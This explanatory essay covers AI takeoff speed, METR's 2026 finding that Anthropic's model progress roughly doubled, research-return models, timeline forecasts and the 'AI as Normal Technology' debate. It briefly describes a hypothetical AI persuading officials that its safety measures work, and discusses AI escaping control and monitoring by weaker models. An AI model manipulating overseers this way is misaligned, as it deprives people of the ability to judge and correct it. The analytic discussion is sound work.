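*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that the benefits of AI spreading before an intelligence explosion outweigh the drawbacks. More governments could use AI to make better decisions, and while more groups might be able to develop biological weapons, AI might also strengthen defences against them. How far this holds depends on the danger. Defenders can use AI to find and repair a software flaw before an attacker exploits it, but one careless developer might be enough to create an AI beyond human control.

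The fourth objection is that safety research may take longer than even a slow takeoff. If a takeoff lasts N years and the research needs N + 1, the research comes too late, however large N is. Adding researchers helps only up to a point, because some work has to happen in sequence and scientists take time to settle disagreements. Geologists, for example, took decades to accept plate tectonics. Every developer of powerful AI would also have to accept and apply the necessary safety methods that researchers discovered.

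Christiano answers that AI will speed up safety research as well. By the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research in general, he expects them to be able to greatly accelerate work on alignment. But the same systems would also shorten the takeoff. If they made both kinds of research five times faster, a ten-year safety programme would take two years, but the six years of capability research it needed to finish ahead of would take just over one. AI assistance helps safety research finish first only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if people deliberately direct more of it towards safety.

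### Output as a late signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objected to using world output to measure takeoff. He argued that the important date for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argued that this could happen years before economic growth speeds up, because transforming an economy and gaining control over it require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

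AI can raise world output noticeably only if it is cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers, and if companies build factories and reorganise their businesses. Gaining political influence might require much less. Kokotajlo imagined a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It would be far too expensive to run the economy, but it might be clever enough to persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that the critics were alarmists. People could lose control at that stage, before the takeoff showed up in economic statistics. If the economy then took four years to double, and later doubled in one, the takeoff would still be slow by Christiano's definition.

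His historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was apparently still on its old trend, and the Industrial Revolution had not begun. The people they had conquered would have gained little from watching global growth figures. The example is weaker if one looks at growth in the conquering countries. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, so someone watching the right countries might have seen the change coming.

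Davidson accepts that economic figures lag behind AI capabilities and may not change until long after dangerous abilities exist. In his model, which includes the kind of bottleneck that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe, even unlimited AI thinking would raise output only about fourfold if the amount of machinery and the level of technology stayed fixed. Regulation could also hold back AI's economic impact for decades after a sudden jump in capabilities.

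Output can also give little warning when AI enters the economy smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the five years ending with that doubling, total output would grow by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The first four years together fall just short of a doubling, so this path lies almost exactly on Christiano's boundary between slow and fast. An official who waited for annual growth to reach 20% would have only two more years before AI was producing three-quarters of total output.

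The objection shows that a takeoff may be slow by a measure that has little to do with safety, not that slow takeoffs are dangerous. Kokotajlo proposed judging the speed by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures have occurred, whether people are worried, how many different developers and kinds of AI there are, and how much the world has already changed. These conditions are harder to measure than output, but they are what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff.

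### When extra time makes people safer

Extra time reduces risk only if people learn from each stage. Suppose a takeoff passes through ten generations of AI and each carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%, no better than taking a single step with an 18% risk. If developers learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total would be just under 4%. Learning this way requires the faults of weaker systems to resemble those of stronger ones, and developers to correct the causes of a failure instead of training the AI to stop displaying it.

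Someone also has to recognise the evidence and pass it on. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes its framework for tracking signs that AI systems are escaping human control and reporting those signs to policymakers while control can still be regained. Monitors have to examine the AI systems themselves, including those that companies use only internally, because growth figures may come too late.

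*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that warning shots now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that almost nobody is planning what to do after one, especially if its meaning is ambiguous. During a crisis, officials tend to adopt whatever policy is ready and looks easy, so governments need to work out a plan for restricting a dangerous system before an incident makes such a plan popular.

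Finally, developers must be able to slow down once they see a reason to. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year. He urges companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the most advanced AI, and an American company that saw problems in its own models would no longer be able to slow down.

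## How fast AI progress was accelerating in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published eleven days before Christiano's interview, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mainly because of AI. Several forecasters then decided that an intelligence explosion could well begin in 2027. Steady progress at the old pace now looks less likely, at least at Anthropic. But the doubling alone doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because AI could speed up research once and progress could then continue at the new pace for years.

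### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

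As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates when employees first got access to them. METR did not test these models itself, but with this data it could put them on the same timeline as released ones.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

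The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Ten years of progress at the old rate would take about nine years at a ratio of 1.1 and about three and a half at 2.9.

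The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look larger than they were, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR drew on benchmarks and other evidence to judge that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right.

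Another uncertainty is whether Anthropic's progress became permanently faster or simply jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of released models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that hard to defend. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pair of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump would not speed up the following year's progress.

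Progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR therefore had to consider separately how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI doing the research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

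METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

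People were still directing the research. METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to.

When a company progresses twice as fast, its researchers may be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

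1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four, algorithms would have to contribute three. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate.
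2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the desired speedup. Algorithmic progress that is two to three times faster therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times as much.

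Anthropic staff, voting with emoji reactions in informal polls, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Cotra finds the match with her estimate striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can misjudge how long a task would have taken them without help, and doing their own work faster may not shorten the wait for a training run.

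Figures on code have the same limitation. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

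### What Anthropic kept from the public

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

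Outsiders can therefore argue about the benchmark scores but cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The same problem affects the outlook for 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them.

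Partway through the study, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have shown whether safety research was getting a share of the extra speed. The previous section's argument about safety research winning the race depends on safety research getting that share.

The public also heard about the acceleration late. In August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI in its published risk report but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

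The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it had already done so.

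### When acceleration feeds on itself

If AI eventually does all AI research, the result will depend on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues calculate r from a standard model in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, given that researchers may duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software gets better. Under full automation, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is λ divided by β.

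Suppose, for example, that β is 1, close to the average of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, so that λ equals r. Suppose also that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, their figure for recent gains in training efficiency. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
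| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 29 months | 11.4 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 6 days | 1.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When r is 0.7, progress slows but does not stop, and society has eleven years to adapt to that improvement. When r is 1.5, the first five doublings take about a year and the next five about ten weeks. The formula then predicts infinite progress before the sixteenth month, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1.

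Chan and colleagues take their evidence on r from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research, based on their history, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using the averages of λ and β, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

But the 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when rapidly growing computing power made some of the software gains possible. They could also be too low, because most leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

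The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, the first of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues describe. The worked example leaves out the other three:

- **Computing power.** If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers have sometimes extrapolated successfully from very small ones.
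- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** In one theoretical model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such tasks. Researchers lack data on which tasks these will be and how much they would slow progress.
- **Slow processes.** Because training runs take months, a doubling every six days would be possible only if developers could keep improving a model without retraining it from the start, or could train models much faster.

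We cannot infer r from METR's estimate, because in this model a sudden increase in research labour speeds up progress even when r is well below 1, just as hiring thousands of excellent researchers would. But when r is low, the extra speed gradually disappears, because ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI adds labour.

### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that developers already need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that they may need better AI simply to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and says that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

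Part of Naam's case in September was that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that part, although an increase of 1.4 times across all developers is far from a runaway. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains had not yet reached the level an explosion requires, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. A gap of five to ten times is two or three doublings in the strength of the loop, which would be reassuring if the loop strengthened slowly but much less so if its strength doubled every year.

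Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, makes a different objection. He thinks AI can automate research tasks without automating research as a whole, and that even automated research might not produce faster progress. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It remains unclear whether users are better off.

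Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If that work took a tenth of a researcher's time and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could work at most ten times faster. He welcomes this limit because it gives people regular opportunities to check what AI is doing.

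He also warns that individual productivity and collective progress can move in opposite directions. Scientists have become more productive as individuals while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if researchers who use the same models all pursue similar ideas.

METR's assessment answers part of this objection, because it measured how quickly the models improved rather than how many tasks AI had taken over. But it measured improvement on well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best. Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported new tests that included tasks requiring judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring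 philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects these weaknesses to how developers train models. Models learn quickly when a computer can check their answers, as it can in coding and mathematics, but it may take months to see whether a new research direction was a good choice. If choosing a direction continues to require human judgment, AI could keep getting better at experiments without taking over the decisions about which ones to run.

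### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this figure to 75%. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be true, because the first covers many measures of progress and the second covers only how much AI speeds up research.

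The project's members now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

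They calculate that by November, AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the probability of this had been below 4%. Among the model's simulations that matched the new figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. The forecast also depends on METR's estimate of the acceleration, which is uncertain. If progress sped up to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. If the true figure were 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times.

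Others revised their forecasts less or started from different positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn as people do, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year, which is a more demanding milestone than automated research.

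In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

So the probability of no explosion before 2029 is about 80% for Erdil and less than 50% for Kokotajlo. These two do not represent the whole field, and many researchers reject the idea of an explosion. Still, their disagreement means governments cannot ignore either possibility. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is inadequate if it assumes there will be more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

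### Signs that would distinguish the paths

The scores of the next models should help show whether the acceleration is continuing. If Anthropic's models return to gaining about 15 points a year, a single jump or temporary causes would explain much of what METR saw. If they continue at about 29, progress is faster but steady. An intelligence explosion would require the annual gain to keep rising. However, more models are getting nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, so scores could level off even if the models keep improving. Evaluators will need harder tests to tell whether progress has slowed.

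If the ratio for all developers rose from 1.4 towards Anthropic's 1.9, one company's hiring or an unusually slow period before October 2025 would be less likely to explain the acceleration.

The time software efficiency takes to double, currently 4.5 months, would be a more direct sign. If it kept shrinking after AI had taken over most research, while computing power grew no faster than before, r would probably be above 1. To estimate r properly, researchers also need to know how companies divide their spending between human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI researchers. If a company spent much more on running AI researchers and progress hardly changed, a shortage of computing power for experiments would be a likely explanation.

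Anthropic's figures on automation can test the AI Futures Project's forecast against Narayanan's. They show how much of the company's research AI does at each level of independence, and the highest level was still at 0% in September. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from these figures to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan predicts that the share of work AI does with only broad supervision could approach 100% without a sudden change in the pace of progress. If that share approaches 100% and scores keep rising by about the same amount each year, he will have been right about the bottleneck. METR's judgment tasks could give an earlier indication, since models that designed useful evaluations would be taking over some of the work he expects humans to keep doing.

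A deliberate slowdown would make all these signs harder to interpret. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. If companies followed that advice, scores would rise more slowly even if r were well above 1, and someone who saw only the scores might mistake the delay for a natural limit. Progress could accelerate again as soon as companies stopped holding back.

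Companies hold most of the information that would prevent this mistake. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports that could cover the pace of algorithmic improvement, the share of research contributions that AI produces, and the remaining bottlenecks. Anthropic removed some of the same kinds of information from METR's assessment, so a government that wants to know which path AI progress is on may have to require companies to disclose it, at least in confidence.

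## AI as a normal technology that spreads over decades

Even if AI companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, the rest of society may not change any faster. Narayanan argued this with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. If they are right, societies have time to prepare for most of AI's effects. But criminals and terrorists can misuse AI before most organisations have adapted to it, so Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse separately.

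### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things when they call AI normal. They describe today's AI as a tool and reject the common picture of it as something like a separate species. They predict that it will remain a tool for the foreseeable future, though they consider this the median outcome, not a certainty. They also recommend treating it as a tool, because they believe people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

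Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that both authors reviewed in draft, reduces their argument to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep humans in the loop even when removing them looks profitable. The prediction depends partly on this choice, so it could fail if companies removed humans from the loop, even though the advice was good.

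AI could be a "normal" technology and still become far more capable than it is today. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they care more about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people working unaided. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they do it.

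They also made two testable predictions. They think AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe elections involve so much chance that good human forecasters are already close to the best possible performance, unlike in chess, where rapid calculation gives computers a decisive advantage.

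### What slows each stage

A new AI method has to pass through four stages before it changes an economy. The original essay calls the last stage diffusion, but Narayanan calls it adaptation in a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Adaptation is the clearer name because "diffusion" can also mean the last two stages together.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it | How to measure it |
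|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method, such as large language models | Crowding around popular ideas, limited hardware | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies turn the method into a product, such as an AI code editor | Unreliable results, safety testing, unwritten knowledge | Trials with working professionals |
| Adoption | People start using the product | Learning what it is good for and where it fails | Surveys of use |
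| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change around it | Reorganisation, regulation, the need for many parties to agree | Economic statistics |

Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, which slowed invention. The essay also cites Chu and Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields with more papers. AI systems that do research might overcome this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, but say their forecast holds even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast, because the forecast depends on the later stages.

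As an example of innovation, "AI as Normal Technology" compares two systems that improved through practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, since losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, because better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which is then used to improve the software. But developers could expand testing only a little each round without endangering people, and the process took more than two decades.

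*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, objects that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The delay in self-driving cars would then come from how much data current AI needs, which developers can reduce, rather than from a limit set by the outside world. This is a good answer about how fast AI could learn to drive, but a weaker one about how fast a company could prove its cars are safe. A teenager's bad driving endangers the people near one car, whereas a fault in a company's software is present in every car it sells, so regulators would still want evidence from a great many miles of driving.

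Benchmarks can hide how much work remains at this stage. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single correct answer, such as deciding how to argue a case. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests, but when used in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

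Narayanan and Kapoor judge AI adoption by hours of use as well as number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, equivalent to people getting a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI. Generative AI reached 40% adoption within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But computers were expensive, and their owners may have used them far more.

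Adaptation takes longest. Factory owners gained little when they first electrified buildings designed around a central steam engine. The benefits came when they gave each machine its own power supply and rearranged the factory around production lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and each industry learned how by experiment. The gains did not appear clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

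These stages depend on one another. Companies need a new method before they can build a product, and they need customers to show them what the product gets wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that a sudden jump in capabilities would not cause an equally sudden jump in economic output. They add that work becomes cheap once machines can do it, and that people then move to tasks machines cannot yet do. If human-level AI were defined as a system that performs every economically valuable task, the threshold would keep moving further away as those tasks changed.

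### Prescriptions, software and a billion users

By late 2026 there was evidence for every stage after invention. On 5 October, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews those for the next 400 after the AI has issued them. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

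This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Regulators set the pace and began with a condition where mistakes are unlikely to be serious. But the stages are measured in patients instead of years, so if the service treated 50 people a day, it would reach its 500th patient in ten days.

Five hundred patients also provide limited evidence. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in every 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 was harmed. That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, but not for insulin or blood thinners. If regulators elsewhere copied the stages without adjusting the number of patients to each drug's danger, gradual approval would protect patients less than it seems to. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

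Software offers a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the highest figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

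The result supports the claim that speeding up one step moves the delay to another, such as deciding what to build, testing it or persuading people to use it. Some of the extra code may have made each release better, which a count of releases would not show. Companies may also need several more years to reorganise around AI, as factories did around electricity. Even so, a forecast of the software industry's growth based on coding activity alone would have been far too high.

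Consumer adoption looks much faster. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had warned against reading too much into such numbers. They noted that after ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, because curious people had already tried it. But by late 2025 the number of users had roughly quadrupled.

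Their stronger point is that people can have access to a capability without using it. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that Narayanan told him fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of paying users tried a reasoning model on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released its first ones. OpenAI later made ChatGPT switch to these models automatically, and their use rose dramatically. This shows how much habit had limited people's use of a capability they already had, and that a company can sometimes remove such a barrier with a single product update.

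Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI adoption feels different from earlier waves. People who bought a computer in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall and had practised on one at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and they lose the learning period that high prices used to provide.

The wider economy had changed little by the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5% (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). Radiologists' jobs and wages were still growing, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. National averages can hide losses in particular kinds of work, and Axios's *1m+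 missing jobs* (2026) reports a shortfall in white-collar employment that may be partly due to AI.

### Why misuse does not wait for diffusion

Thompson admired the essay and largely accepted its account of jobs, but he thought AI's risks were less normal. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, and he pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons as dangers that might require extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, clarifying that their argument about slow diffusion applies to the economy, not to misuse. Attackers do not need to retrain staff or satisfy regulators. The harm they can do depends on whether a capability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society can absorb the attacks that succeed.

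A bank and a gang of thieves might get the same AI on the same day. The bank could spend two years testing it, changing contracts and training employees before its profits rose, while the thieves could try using it against the bank that evening. The bank's slow adoption protects its employees from sudden job losses, but it also delays the bank's use of AI for defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose relying on nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can have a dangerous technology. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has the following features:

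- It restricts an activity because of harm that officials anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when less restrictive measures could reduce the same risk.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal law-making, for example through emergency declarations.

They see restrictions on access to dangerous AI capabilities as ranging from mild to severe, and do not reject them all. They consider export controls on chips modest, and voluntary testing before a model's release a mild step that could give defenders time to prepare. They object to where the policy might lead, because keeping dangerous capabilities out of criminals' hands for good would require governments to license each new model, restrict models that anyone can download and perhaps control where researchers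 may travel.

Nonproliferation can be difficult even when conditions favour it. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, governments needed a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They could enforce the rules to some extent because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI has no equivalent constraint, since its basic techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

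Chips deserve more weight in that comparison. Developers need vast numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, and few companies can make these chips. Governments could therefore delay the first appearance of a capability by restricting access to chips, even if they could not stop people copying a finished model. A delay of a few months may help defenders a good deal if they have the money and staff to use the time.

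Narayanan and Kapoor also think past attempts at restriction should make governments cautious. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making information on the internet. Legislators narrowed the bill to cover only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The federal government also tried to restrict encryption because criminals could use it to hide messages, and it investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

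### Resilience as the main defence

"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience over nonproliferation, because nonproliferation depends on a single barrier that could fail all at once if a technical advance made powerful models much cheaper to train. Narayanan's World Bank talk adds that nonproliferation makes any shock that does come far more sudden. Resilience spreads out the defences, so no single failure exposes everyone.

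For biological attacks, this means making each step after obtaining the information harder. Someone with a recipe for a dangerous virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can try to get past these checks to find gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

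"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that resilience does not prevent all harm. When the internet was young, 15-year-olds could launch attacks that disabled leading shopping sites and search engines, and defences improved only afterwards. The paper suggests that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again, and it lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices among the poorly defended systems at risk. A society can recover from a hospital closing for a week, but it may not get the chance to learn from a pandemic that kills a large part of the population. The case for making resilience the main policy is therefore strongest where society can survive the first failure.

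Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a different argument for AI that escapes human control. They think people can control very capable AI by limiting what it can do, even without ensuring it shares human goals, and they say this does not seem particularly hard. They suggest limits on access, emergency stops, and simpler AI systems that monitor more powerful ones. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about a great deal, but both think control is much harder.

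### The critics and the word "normal"

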